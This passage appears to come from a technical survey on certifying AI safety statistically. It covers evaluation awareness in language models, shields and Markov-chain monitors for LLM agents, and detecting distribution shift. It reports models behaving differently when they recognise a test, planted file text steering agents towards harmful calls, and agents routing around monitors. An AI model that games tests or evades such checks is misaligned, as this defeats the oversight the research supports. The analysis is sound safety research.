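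If a test carried such a note, the measured rate of failing to refuse would be 13.8 points too low on average for these models and prompts. But the researchers told the models they were being tested, so the experiment measures how models act on that information, not how often they would work it out unaided. The researchers also switched off the reasoning mode where a model had one, and the largest model had 72 billion parameters, so the figures don't carry over directly to the strongest current systems.

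Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models, and only one of the 15 pairs had a significant correlation. Models that were better at recognising test transcripts changed their compliance less between framings, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Controlling for model size barely changed this result. We therefore can't safely infer from a high recognition score that a model behaves differently under test, or from a low one that its behaviour is stable.

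Interventions inside the models test cause and effect more directly, but the results differ. Nayan and colleagues shifted the activations of Llama-3.1-8B towards "deployment" or "evaluation" by adding a vector. On 200 harmful requests, the shift towards "deployment" lowered the success rate of attacks by 7.5 points and the shift towards "evaluation" raised it by 7.5 points, while random vectors had no such effect. One would expect the opposite from a model that behaves well only when tested. More worryingly, *Measuring non verbalised eval awareness* reports, also at second hand, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to behave badly when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested.

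The evidence on voiced recognition is just as divided. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the findings on behaviour mixed, and cites a study in which voiced recognition raised Kimi K2.5's refusal rate. *The prompt is the tell not the reasoning trace* describes an experiment with 16,000 runs of eight models, from which its author had attributed a 22-point change in one model's behaviour to remarks about being tested. A replication with new data and an analysis plan fixed in advance found no such effect. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* compared cues from the user with cues from a tool. Removing the responses with voiced recognition did not eliminate the difference in behaviour, and increased it in three models.

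A tester can't validate a certificate just by checking that the model's reasoning never mentions tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites a study that further trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, although they never mentioned being tested.

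## Can language-model agents be certified this way?

In a language-model agent, a language model pursues a goal by making tool calls, such as reading a file or sending a message, and reading the results. For a single reply to a fixed prompt, the only probability to bound is that the reply is harmful. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) samples replies to one prompt, uses a classifier to label the harmful ones, and computes a lower bound on that probability. A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe, but certifying that it is safe requires an upper bound.

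A task with many calls is harder to certify. The agent's next step can depend on its whole transcript of prompts, calls and results. Long transcripts hardly ever repeat, so a tester can't count what follows each one. The possible calls are also open-ended, since a command line accepts any text. Operators replace the model every few months, and counts of the old model's choices don't carry over to the new one. Counting the outcomes of whole runs still works, because it doesn't require tracking states, but the resulting certificate is no longer valid once the model is replaced.

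In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in language-model agents. They found no system with a formally grounded guarantee for a whole task. Runtime monitors, the most mature approach, had guarantees only for single steps or short horizons. Their search ended in May 2026, several months before Baheri and Wei published a bound that covers a whole task.

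### A few facts instead of a transcript

Most of a transcript is irrelevant to any particular kind of harm. *ProbGuard* gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Three yes-or-no facts are enough to check whether the robot is following this rule: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes are up. These facts have at most eight combinations, each of which can serve as one state of a finite model.

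Baheri and Wei do the same for an agent that works on files. Each state records whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it has permission to write, whether it has obtained confirmation, and whether it has already made a destructive call. The actions are types of tool call, such as read, write, delete and send. Another action, halt, hands control to a human and ends the run safely.

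The engineer chooses these facts, so they are an abstraction, like the robot's yard, corridor and lobby, and can likewise leave out something that matters. They describe the environment rather than the model's reasoning, so a program can check them without interpreting any text.

### Counting what one agent does

*ProbGuard* records runs of one agent and counts its moves between states, regardless of the action taken. In its stove example, the agent turned the stove on in 31 of 184 moves from the state "stove off, agent in the kitchen". *ProbGuard* builds a Markov chain from these counts. During a later run, a monitor looks up the current state and uses the chain to compute the probability that the rest of the run stays safe. If this probability falls below a threshold, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

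The chain contains a single estimate for each transition. To avoid zeros, the method adds 1 to the count of every transition that the engineer considers possible, which is known as Laplace smoothing. With k possible successors,

P̂(s, s′) = ( count(s, s′) + 1 ) / ( count(s) + k ).

Smoothing gives an unseen accident a nonzero probability in the model but doesn't bound its true probability. If a state has two possible successors and 30 visits produce no accident, the smoothed estimate of the accident probability is 1/32, or 0.031. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound at 95% confidence is 0.095. If the true probability is just above 0.031, there is about a 39% chance of seeing no accident in 30 visits, in which case the smoothed estimate is too low.

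The guarantee in *ProbGuard* therefore comes from the amount of data. Write p for the true probability of staying safe and p̂ for the value computed from the learned chain. Once every state has enough visits,

Pr over D [ |p̂ − p| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

This also gives a lower bound on p, p̂ − ε, but the margin ε is fixed in advance. With ε = 0.1, which the researchers use, an estimate of 0.99 guarantees only that p is at least 0.89. Interval methods instead compute the margin from whatever data are available, so a small data set produces a weak but valid certificate. A smoothed chain has no guarantee if there is too little data for the chosen ε.

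The amount of data required can be very large because errors in single transitions grow as they pass through the chain. The error in p̂ is at most B times the largest error in any transition, where B is a conditioning number. Each transition must therefore be accurate to ε/B, and the number of visits needed rises with the square of B. For the household tasks, B was between 1 and 481, and the guarantee would have required between 530 and about 100,000 recorded runs. For simulated driving, B was between 10 million and 100 million, because the car stays in the same state for more than 99.9% of the very short time steps. The researchers therefore used plain frequencies instead of smoothed ones for driving, which reduced the requirement to between 185 and 1,016 runs. This weaker guarantee assumes that any unobserved transition has probability zero.

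All the experiments used 30 runs per scenario, so neither guarantee applies to the chains the researchers tested. They acknowledge this and present the results as evidence of useful warnings. For a household agent based on GPT-4o-mini, warnings in the prompt reduced the share of unsafe runs from 40.6% to 14.1%, but task completion also fell, from 59.4% to 47.7%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe runs to 2.6% and task completion to 10.4%. In the driving tests, a threshold of 0.3 produced no false alarms on safe runs, while 0.5 produced a false alarm in 75% of the safe scenarios.

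Even a perfect chain would not certify the agent that receives the warnings, because the researchers learned the chain from an agent without a monitor, and warnings are meant to change the agent's behavior. Switching to a new language model would also require new runs.

### Do agent traces fit a Markov chain?

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also fits a Markov chain to the recorded steps of one agent, with success and failure as the two end states, but adds tests of whether the chain fits. One test, like Baheri and Wei's, checks for dependence on the previous state. The other compares the number of steps to success in the data with the number the chain predicts.

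The researchers generated 15 data sets in which the next state depended on the previous state as well as the current one. The comparison of success times rejected none of them, while the test for memory rejected all 15. A chain can therefore predict success times correctly and still lack the Markov property. A tester needs that property to start the analysis in another state or change a row of the chain's transition matrix.

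In the main test, the researchers used Markov chains to generate seven data sets modelled on published agent frameworks. For each data set, they fitted a chain to 200 runs and compared it with 200 other runs. The predicted share of runs that had succeeded by a given step differed from the observed share by at most 0.053, a difference that random variation among 200 runs can produce by itself. Because all the runs came from Markov chains, the result shows that the procedure can recover such a chain but gives no evidence that real agents' runs form one. The researchers leave tests on real benchmark recordings to future work.

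The method also gives uncertainty intervals, either from a Bayesian prior or by resampling the recorded runs. Neither kind of interval has the guaranteed coverage that a certificate needs. Resampling is especially weak for rare harm, since it can't produce a failure that isn't in the recorded runs.

One of their checks, which could help any tester, compares how often repeated attempts at a task all succeed with how often they would if attempts were independent. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest. Its success rate is 0.5, so five independent attempts would all succeed with probability 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. In fact, all five succeed on half of the tasks. A large gap like this means that something outside the model's states differs between tasks and persists across attempts.

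### Bounding what the environment does

Baheri and Wei count the environment's responses to each type of call in each state instead of modelling the agent. They also place a shield between the agent and its tools. The shield lists the permitted calls for each state, always including halt, and blocks all others before they take effect.

Their bound uses robust value iteration to compute the highest probability of harm instead of the lowest probability of success. At every step, the iteration uses the worst permitted call and the worst row compatible with the logs. The value for the starting state is the certified risk.

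This deals with both the transcript and the replacement of models. A model may base its choice on everything it has read, but the call that takes effect is always one of the permitted ones, and the bound already accounts for the worst of those. The same bound therefore holds for every model behind the shield. Baheri and Wei don't claim this as new, since shields provide it by construction. They contribute a way to obtain the bound from ordinary logs, in which the agent decided which rows to visit, by fixing in advance how many visits to use.

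An algorithm designs the shield. It starts by permitting every call, then removes calls one at a time, preferring to remove those that a goal-directed agent seldom needs, until the certified risk is within a chosen limit. It always succeeds, because a shield that permits only halt has a risk of zero.

The sets of compatible rows are L1 balls, which are much looser than binomial intervals for rare events. Suppose a model has 80 uncertain rows, and one of them has 4,000 visits, two possible successors and no recorded harm. With α = 0.05 divided among the rows, the L1 ball allows a harm probability of 0.032 per call, while a Clopper–Pearson bound allows 0.0018. Clopper–Pearson bounds would work with the same committed number of visits, so if the states have the Markov property, a tester could make the certificate much tighter without new data.

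### A grid, a file system and seven controllers

Baheri and Wei's grid has 49 cells, known probabilities and an unsafe block in the middle. Without a shield, the worst possible agent reaches the block within 16 steps almost every time. The true risk stayed within the certified bound in all of the 100 data sets of 12,000 episodes, each with its own shield, and in all of another 100 data sets of 2,500 episodes. At 95% confidence, 100 successes out of 100 imply that the method works for at least 97% of data sets. This is consistent with its nominal 95%, although the wide margins described earlier made failures unlikely. For one fixed shield, the certified risk fell from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000.

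In the second environment, the simulated file system, an agent has to make an authorized change. Harm there takes more than one call, and the earlier calls do no damage by themselves. The logs came from 4,000 episodes of a competent scripted agent that never took a harmful route. The researchers built five shields from these logs and set an adversarial agent against each of them. The results are averages over 200 repetitions:

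| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with adversarial agent | State-call pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Certified for the scripted agent only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| L1 balls | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

Harm had never occurred in the logs, so the shield that treated estimates as exact assigned it a probability of zero. The shield therefore permitted every call and certified a risk of zero, but the adversarial agent caused harm every time. The certificate for the scripted agent was correct, but it did not apply to any other agent.

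For calls with too little data, the L1 shield used the worst case among the outcomes the engineer had listed as possible for each call. This restriction let it permit most rare calls and still certify a risk of 0.00. Counts alone could hardly give such a low figure, because an L1 ball around a few thousand visits leaves a margin of several percent wherever harm is a possible outcome. The zero almost certainly means that, according to the list, no sequence of permitted calls leads to harm. If so, the file-system result depends mainly on the engineer's knowledge of the tools, and only the grid really tests the statistics. If the list omitted a possible outcome, the certificate would be invalid no matter how many logs there were.

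The researchers then put seven controllers behind the same L1 shield: the scripted agent, and three Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each run with and without randomness in its choice of words. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of the 150, text planted in a file tried to steer the agent towards harmful calls. When the shield blocked a call, the model could try again, and a fourth refusal in a row ended the episode. Percentages for the five controllers that the paper lists separately:

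| Controller | Unsafe, no shield | Unsafe, shield | Success, no shield | Success, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| 1.5B, no randomness | 70.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3B, no randomness | 78.7 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 38.7 |
| 7B, no randomness | 20.7 | 0.0 | 55.3 | 55.3 |
| 7B, with randomness | 21.3 | 0.0 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

None of the 1,050 episodes behind the shield ended in harm. Each of the seven controllers had 150 clean episodes, which gives an upper bound of 2% on its probability of harm, at 95% confidence. This bound holds for all seven at once without dividing α. The first episodes of all seven controllers can be treated as one trial, the second episodes as another, and so on. A trial fails if any controller causes harm, so the 2% bound from 150 clean trials applies to every controller. Baheri and Wei also give a bound of 0.29% on the average over all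 controllers, which requires the controllers' episodes to be independent of each other. They report a single count of attacked episodes, which suggests that every controller faced the same attacks. If so, only the 2% bound is safe to use.

Run without randomness, the 7-billion-parameter model caused harm in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes and in no others. The shield prevented all 31 cases by blocking one call in each attacked episode. The 3-billion-parameter model completed more tasks with the shield, because when the shield refused a call, the model went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

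The smallest model, run without randomness, never completed its task, but its certificate is as good as the others' because the bound covers only the "avoid" part of the reach-avoid probability. Bounding the probability of success as well requires counting successes over whole runs of a particular model. The 7-billion-parameter model, run without randomness, succeeded in 83 of 150 episodes, which gives a lower bound of about 48% on its success probability. This bound applies only to that model with this shield and this mix of tasks and attacks.

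### Which changes does the bound survive?

The bound still holds if the operator changes the model, its prompt or its randomness, or if an attacker plants instructions in what the model reads. The bound also covers a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because that model must still choose from the permitted calls.

In return, Baheri and Wei require everything on the other side of the shield to stay the same, including the environment, the interface, the permissions, the abstraction and the definition of harm. They also exclude environments that respond differently to different agents. In their file system, each read obtains confirmation with probability 0.5, whichever model makes the call. In an office, a person might give the confirmation, and a more persuasive model might get it more often. The row for that call would then depend on the model, and bounds computed from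 the old logs would no longer apply.

Grouping calls by type can also hide differences between models, much as a cell hides the robot's exact position. Suppose "delete" is a single action that is harmful only when the file is a backup. A careful agent deletes 4,000 files, none of them backups, so the L1 ball allows a probability of harm of at most 0.032 per deletion. If a new model chooses a backup half the time, the true probability is 0.5. The environment hasn't changed, but the bound was computed from logs that reflect the old agent's choice of files. The engineer has to split "delete" into two actions or record the type of file in the state, which Baheri and Wei require for every argument that affects safety.

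### When the tools themselves fail

Some safeguards are unreliable. A redaction tool may leave a name in a document, and a personal-data detector may miss an address. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) tests such a tool on examples with known answers to put a Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate. The method then combines the bounds for all the tools an agent has used so far, and blocks the agent's next call if the probability of a policy violation could exceed a threshold.

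Suppose an agent redacts file A, merges it with file B and wants to send the result to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the result is sensitive with probability

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But the tool may fail on the kind of data in file A, and only when file B is harmless. The probability is then 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, the highest value the three figures allow. With a limit of 0.3, a monitor that assumes independence lets the agent send the file, while one that uses the worst case blocks it.

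The adversary here chooses how failures coincide. An IMDP lacks this protection because it treats each step as an independent draw given the state. If a tool processes a document twice and always misses the same name on the second pass that it missed on the first, multiplying its failure probabilities gives p², but the true value is p. The tester made the same mistake with glare, and the remedy for an IMDP is again to record the hidden condition in the state.

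Finding the exact worst case requires considering every combination of facts, and each added fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues solve an easier problem that tracks only pairs of facts, and prove that its answer is never below the exact one. On recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, the pairwise calculation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average and blocked every call that the exact calculation would have blocked. On the command-line tasks with a risk limit of 0.2, a simulation that assumed independence blocked only 60% of those calls. The researchers generated the failure probabilities at random, so the experiment tests how the bounds combine but not whether anyone can measure them for real tools.

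A bound that allows for any dependence between failures becomes loose in long runs. If an agent makes 100 calls and each fails with probability 0.01, the worst-case probability of at least one failure is 1, compared with 0.63 if failures are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues identify this growth towards 1 as the main limitation of their approach. They also assume that attackers can't influence how often a tool fails. That assumption is hard to defend for a detector that reads attacker-written text, because the measured failure rate applies only to inputs like those in the test.

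### From a sandbox to current agents

Baheri and Wei used small language models in their experiment, but a stronger model poses no additional risk as far as the listed calls and states go. Their theorem covers any sequence of permitted calls. On the grid, they also tested one shield against the worst possible agent, which reached the unsafe block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes, well below the certified 7.2%.

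A stronger model is more likely to find something that isn't on the list. In the file-system experiment, each model answered by naming one tool from a short menu, so it could not write a program or choose an unexpected argument. The researchers built the file system themselves and knew every route to harm when they chose the four facts. A model with 7 billion parameters that follows planted instructions is also not searching for gaps in the shield. The 1,050 clean episodes are therefore evidence that the shield stops the kinds of harm its designers modelled, but very little evidence that an engineer could list all the kinds that matter in a real system.

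Many current agents write and run their own scripts, which Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider impossible to model in advance. If "run a script" is a single type of call, almost any state can follow it, including unsafe ones. The shield has to forbid this call when there are few logs. If there are many, the row reflects the scripts that earlier models happened to write, which is the deleted-backups problem on a larger scale. An operator could run scripts in a container that blocks access to anything valuable, but the safety argument would then depend on the container.

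Forbidding calls may also leave an agent that achieves little. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that this finding comes from a single study. A certificate over whole runs would at least count those other routes, provided that its states can represent them. For now, the approach suits agents, such as refund assistants, that have a small, fixed set of tools and a few clearly defined kinds of irreversible harm. The published experiments don't support using it to certify a general coding agent.

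## Which methods extend a certificate to new conditions?

An operator can swap the model behind a shield, but the certificate still depends on the environment behaving as it did in the logs. If it might not, a tester can compare the old intervals with data from the new environment, sample many environments instead of one, widen the intervals to allow for change, or monitor for change after deployment. Each option replaces the assumption of unchanged conditions with a different one, and each has a drawback.

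### Checking the old intervals against new data

Suppose the delivery robot has a certificate from one building and its owner wants to use that certificate in another. The proof by induction only requires the true rows to lie within the intervals. If the second building's rows lie within the first building's intervals, the certificate's lower bound holds there too.

Peper and colleagues built a procedure on this idea for systems that estimate position from images. They assume that the controller and the laws of motion are known and fixed, so a new environment can only affect the estimates. They divide the state space into cells and count how often each estimate occurs in each cell. The counts give Clopper–Pearson intervals, and the controller and laws of motion determine which cells can follow each estimate. A model checker then computes the worst case for the whole run. The model draws new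 image noise at every step, so it can't represent glare that lasts for a whole run.

In the new environment, they record estimates again and apply Bayes' rule in each cell. The prior is a uniform Dirichlet distribution, the generalization of the beta distribution to more than two outcomes, which treats all possible rows as equally plausible. If estimate i occurs nᵢ times in the new data, the distribution over rows becomes

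Dirichlet( 1 + n₁, 1 + n₂, …, 1 + n_K ).

The researchers draw many rows from this distribution and use the share that lies within the old intervals as the cell's score. The score estimates the probability, given the new data and the prior, that the old intervals still hold in that cell.

For the robot's corridor, the old interval for a collision runs from 0 to 0.00409. After n clean visits in the new building, the score is

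1 − (1 − 0.00409)ⁿ⁺¹,

which is 0.34 after 100 visits and 0.98 after 1,000. A low score can therefore mean that the building is different or just that there is little data. A score of 0.95 takes 731 clean visits. But 732 clean visits in the new building would give a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 0.00409 at 95% confidence by themselves. The old data save one visit, because the uniform prior makes no use of them.

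The check is more useful when estimates are easier to collect than complete runs. An engineer could push the robot through the new building with its motors off and compare the camera's estimates with measured positions, without risking a collision.

### A certified 0.69 for a system that never failed

In their main test, Peper and colleagues simulated an agent that starts at (0, 0) and has 100 steps to come within 2 units of a target at (10, 10) without touching either of two walls. The agent knows its own position but gets only noisy estimates of the target's. The researchers used 576 cells and collected 200 estimates in each.

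With α = 0.05, the certified success probability was 0.691 from the starting point and 0.843 from (7.5, 7.5). Yet the agent succeeded in every run across four sets of 1,000 under the original conditions. Counting successes in any one set would give a lower bound of 0.997. The certified values are much lower because the model's adversary can pick both the worst row and the worst position within the cell at every step.

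The four unshifted data sets scored between 0.65 and 0.78. With a constant offset added to the estimates, all ten shifted data sets scored 0. However, these shifts were large enough to reduce the success rate to 50.5% in the mildest case and 2.5% in the most severe. Ten ordinary runs would reveal even the mildest shift with 99.9% probability.

Peper and colleagues counted an environment as changed only if its success rate was clearly outside the certified range. They left out all smaller shifts because these didn't allow a clear verdict. The experiment therefore shows that the score can recognise a drastic change, but not how it behaves near the boundary of the range, where a tester most needs help.

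They also varied the width of the cells, with α fixed at 0.05:

| Cell width | Certified success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.036 | 0.464 |
| 0.8 | 0.067 | 0.450 |
| 0.75 | 0.695 | 0.314 |
| 0.5 | 0.9998 | 0.406 |

Narrower cells give the adversary less choice of position, which raises the certified probability. They also leave less new data in each cell, which probably explains the generally lower scores. The last row is hard to reconcile with the main test, where the same cell width and α gave 0.691. The noise or the starting point may have been different, but the paper doesn't explain the gap, so it is unclear from these figures how pessimistic the method is.

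For the toy car that must climb a hill, the certified probability was 0.9991, but this was for states where the car is already moving fast and only a few steps from the goal. The new data for the car had the same image noise as the old data, so this experiment didn't test a shift.

### A median can hide a polished floor

Each score above is the median over cells. If the robot's yard and corridor both score 0.98 in the new building but the lobby, which has a freshly polished floor, scores 0, the median is still 0.98. With 576 cells, 287 could score 0 without changing the median.

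Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with few new observations get low scores and drag the minimum down. But their theorem for new environments requires every row to lie within its intervals. Even the minimum, which they call conservative, is too high for this purpose. The method treats cells as independent, so the probability that all the rows fit is the product of the scores. If the median is 0.78, at least half of the cells score 0.78 or less. Even if the new runs had visited only 50 cells, the product would be at most

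0.78²⁵ ≈ 0.002.

The theorem therefore gives almost no assurance about an environment that hasn't changed. As printed, it also states its confidence as a probability over the draw of new data, but the score is a degree of belief about the environment given the data, and it depends on the prior.

The original certificate has a related gap, because its procedure divides α among the possible estimates within a cell but not among the cells. Each cell's row is right with at least 95% confidence, so up to 29 of the 576 rows could be wrong on average. A certificate for the whole run requires dividing α among all pairs of state and observation, as *Interval POMDP Shielding* does. For the toy car, with 1,008 cells, 11 possible estimates and 100 images per cell, this would raise the upper bound on the probability of an estimate that never occurred from 0.059 to 0.122.

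### Sampling whole environments

A vendor with many future customers can't collect data in each building beforehand. But they can treat buildings as random draws from a population and certify how the robot will do in the next one. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, develop this approach for systems such as a drone whose wind conditions change from day to day. They draw N environments at random, compute a lower bound on the policy's success probability in each, and take the lowest, J̃. The guarantee has the form

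Pr over data [ Pr over new environments ( success probability < J̃ ) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − η.

If the tester knew each success probability exactly, ε would follow from a familiar argument. More than a share ε of environments can be worse than J̃ only if all N draws missed the worst share ε. So ε is the Clopper–Pearson bound for a clean record, with environments in place of visits:

ε = 1 − η^(1/N).

For 300 environments and 99% confidence, ε is 0.015.

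In practice the tester has to learn each environment from sampled trajectories. Schnitzer and colleagues build an IMDP for each one and allow each a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong. Requiring all 300 to be right would use up to 0.03 of error probability, three times the total allowance of 0.01. Their theorem therefore tolerates a few wrong lower bounds and, in return, treats the same number of sampled environments as if they had performed worse than J̃. This raises ε to 0.027. (Their formula would also permit 0.022, by tolerating one wrong bound instead of two.)

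They tested this with up to a million trajectories in each of the 300 environments. To check the guarantee, they drew 1,000 new environments for each model:

| Model | Lowest true success | Certified J̃ | New environments below J̃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.3% |
| Aircraft | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.4% |
| Vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.4% |

All three shares are well below the certified 2.7%. A tester can also set aside the worst few environments to get a higher J̃. Setting aside ten raised ε to 0.075, and 5.7% of new environments then fell below J̃ for the drone.

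The IMDPs in these tests use the corrected Wilson interval, whose coverage is doubtful at such high confidence levels. Clopper–Pearson intervals would fix this without changing the rest of the method. The theorem also works with any other valid lower bound for each environment, including one from counting whole runs. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) uses whole-run counts and needs no finite model. Its tasks may differ in goals as well as dynamics, and the number of samples doesn't grow with the size of the state space. One toy example uses 250 tasks with 1,000 runs each.

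The hardest requirement to meet is the number of environments. A simulator can easily generate hundreds, but a vendor may have access to only ten real buildings. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 clean visits to each stage in each building. If the tester reserves half of α = 0.05 for the choice of buildings and divides the rest among the ten models, J̃ is 0.979 and ε is 0.31. With 95% confidence, the robot succeeds at least 97.9% of the time in at least 69% of new buildings. More runs in the same ten buildings would raise the 97.9% but not the 69%.

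The guarantee still assumes unchanged conditions, but now only the population of buildings has to stay the same. A new building may differ from every building in the sample if it comes from that population. The guarantee doesn't apply if the ten test sites were warehouses and the next customer is a hospital, or if customers with difficult buildings are more likely to buy the robot.

### Leaving room for change

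If the tester knows which contexts to expect, they can count transitions separately in each and compute one certificate per context. The lowest of these is valid for every mix of the contexts, because an average of failure rates can't exceed the largest of them. The main drawback is that the tester needs a set of runs for each context. They also have to divide α among more intervals, but this lowers the certificate only slightly. With dry and wet floors and 1,000 clean visits to each stage on each floor, the robot's certificate falls from 0.9878 to 0.9857.

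Taking the lowest certificate is valid only if a context lasts for the whole run. If conditions can change during a run, the tester can instead merge the intervals, using the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound from any context. Schnitzer and colleagues merge intervals to train cautious policies, though not to certify them. Suppose the upper bound on a collision is 0.02 in the yard by day, 0.02 in the corridor by night, and 0.004 for every other stage and time. Day and night each have a certificate of 0.972. The merged model uses 0.02 for both the yard and the corridor, which lowers the certificate to 0.957.

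When nobody can list the possible changes, the tester can assume a limit on how far any probability may move and widen every interval by that amount. *Interval POMDP Shielding* presents its Clopper–Pearson intervals as protection against "deployment shift", a change in the probabilities within a state, because the intervals allow for a range of probabilities, which may vary from step to step.

But the width of a Clopper–Pearson interval reflects only how much data the tester has. After 1,000 visits to the corridor without a collision, the interval would still contain the true collision probability if that probability rose to 0.004. After 100,000 such visits, the upper bound is 0.00004, and the same rise would put the true probability far outside the interval. More testing therefore leaves less room for change, even though the building is just as likely to change. A tester who wants a margin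 for change has to add it separately.

That margin adds up over the steps of a run. Suppose the tester knows that the robot never collided under the old conditions, and declares that the collision probability may rise by δ at every step. Over T steps, the certificate is then (1 − δ)ᵀ:

| Declared rise δ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
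| 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 0.904 | 0.366 | 0.00004 | 0 |

When the loss is small, it is roughly T · δ. Similarly, allowing for hidden memory causes a loss of up to T · η / 2. To keep the first loss below 1% over 1,000 steps, the tester would have to declare that no step's risk rises by more than about 0.00001, a limit too small for any realistic test to confirm.

The adversary in this table produces the failure rate that a robot would have if its risk really rose by δ at every step. But assuming that every step gets worse is usually unrealistic. If only the lobby floor can change, the tester can widen only the lobby's interval. Adding 0.01 there lowers the robot's three-stage certificate from 0.988 to 0.978, however many steps the robot spends elsewhere.

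An engineer can't determine δ from data collected under the old conditions, but can work backwards from the lowest acceptable success rate. If that is 98%, the robot's certificate still holds if the collision probability of every stage rises by up to 0.0026. Reporting this figure lets a customer judge whether the rise in their building might exceed it, which is easier than choosing δ in the abstract.

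Akshay and colleagues derive a similar tolerance for certificates that a system will eventually reach its target. Their certificate is a function V of the state, such as the expected number of steps remaining, that falls by at least 1 per step on average in the learned model. If B is its largest value and η the error in the model, the average fall under the true probabilities is at least

1 − B · η.

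The certificate therefore carries over if B · η is below 1. A rare transition makes this condition very strict. If an automatic door opens once in 1,000 steps on average, B is at least 1,000, so η has to be below 0.001. In the researchers' tests, the condition failed wherever a rare transition made B large, yet the certificate remained valid on the changed model in every case. A certificate can therefore still be valid when the condition fails. However, these tests covered only whether a system ever reaches its goal, not the probability of an accident on the way.

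### Watching for change after deployment

The operator can also keep counting transitions once the robot is in use, and withdraw the certificate when the new counts no longer fit the intervals. Peper and colleagues cite earlier work on monitoring a model's validity at run time, though their own check happens before deployment. Monitoring doesn't require the operator to predict how conditions will change, but it assumes that the change shows up in the recorded transitions and that the operator can tolerate whatever happens before detecting it.

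The alarm needs a rule that remains valid however often the operator looks at the data, such as a confidence sequence. If the operator has a particular new collision rate r in mind, a likelihood ratio detects it faster. Let u be the certified upper bound on the collision rate. The ratio starts at 1, and the operator multiplies it by r / u after each collision and by (1 − r) / (1 − u) after each clean delivery, raising the alarm when it reaches 1/α. If the true rate is at most u, the ratio doesn't grow on average, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α by Ville's inequality.

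If the collision rate is r from the first delivery onwards, the average number of deliveries before the alarm is at least

ln(1/α) / ( r · ln(r/u) + (1 − r) · ln((1 − r)/(1 − u)) ).

No other rule with the same limit on false alarms, and certain to detect the change eventually, can have an average below this figure. For the robot's corridor, with u = 0.00409 and α = 0.05, it gives:

| New collision rate | Deliveries before the alarm | Collisions before the alarm |
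|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 7,600 | 46 |
| 0.01 | 980 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 190 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 1 |

Small changes take longest to detect and cause the most collisions before the alarm. Large changes are detected quickly, but the alarm still relies on collisions as evidence. If polished floors cause a crash in 20% of deliveries, the first crash comes after five deliveries on average, and the alarm usually follows at that crash or the next. That is too late if a single crash could kill someone.

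A change is even harder to detect if it comes after a long clean record. With r = 0.02, each clean delivery multiplies the ratio by 0.984, so 1,000 clean deliveries reduce it to about one ten-millionth, and it would take ten extra collisions to offset that. The operator can avoid this by starting a new record every 1,000 deliveries, but each new record adds another chance of a false alarm. At α = 0.05, an unchanged robot could then cause a false alarm about once in 20,000 deliveries.

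Monitoring detects a change much sooner when the operator can observe something more common than a collision. Suppose the share of runs on which the robot brakes at the blind corner falls from 90% to 50%, which raises the corridor's collision rate to 0.006. An operator who counts only collisions needs at least 7,600 deliveries on average to detect this. If the operator also records braking, and the lower end of the old interval for its frequency is 0.88, the same formula reduces that minimum to seven deliveries. The chance of a collision in seven deliveries is about 4%.

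This is a practical reason to monitor individual transitions instead of whole runs, even if the certificate itself came from whole runs. But monitoring transitions only helps if the failure has a visible precursor, because the operator has nothing to count beforehand if the policy acts normally until it causes harm.

After an alarm, the operator also needs a safe fallback, such as stopping the robot. But stopping may be dangerous if the robot is carrying something through a fire door at the time. If a hundred robots share the same software, pooling their records reduces the number of hours before an alarm, but all hundred are at risk until then.

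### A context that never appears before deployment

Suppose the safety crew wore reflective vests at every test run in every building. None of the three methods would then reveal that the robot brakes less often when it sees no vest, because a robot that ignores vests could have produced the same runs. New data from a second building don't help if the crew comes along. Sampling 300 buildings doesn't help either, because a run without vests has no chance of entering the sample. (Sampling does protect against kinds of building that the sample missed by chance, since ε allows for those.) The tester also can't compute a separate interval for runs without vests, because there are no data from such runs.

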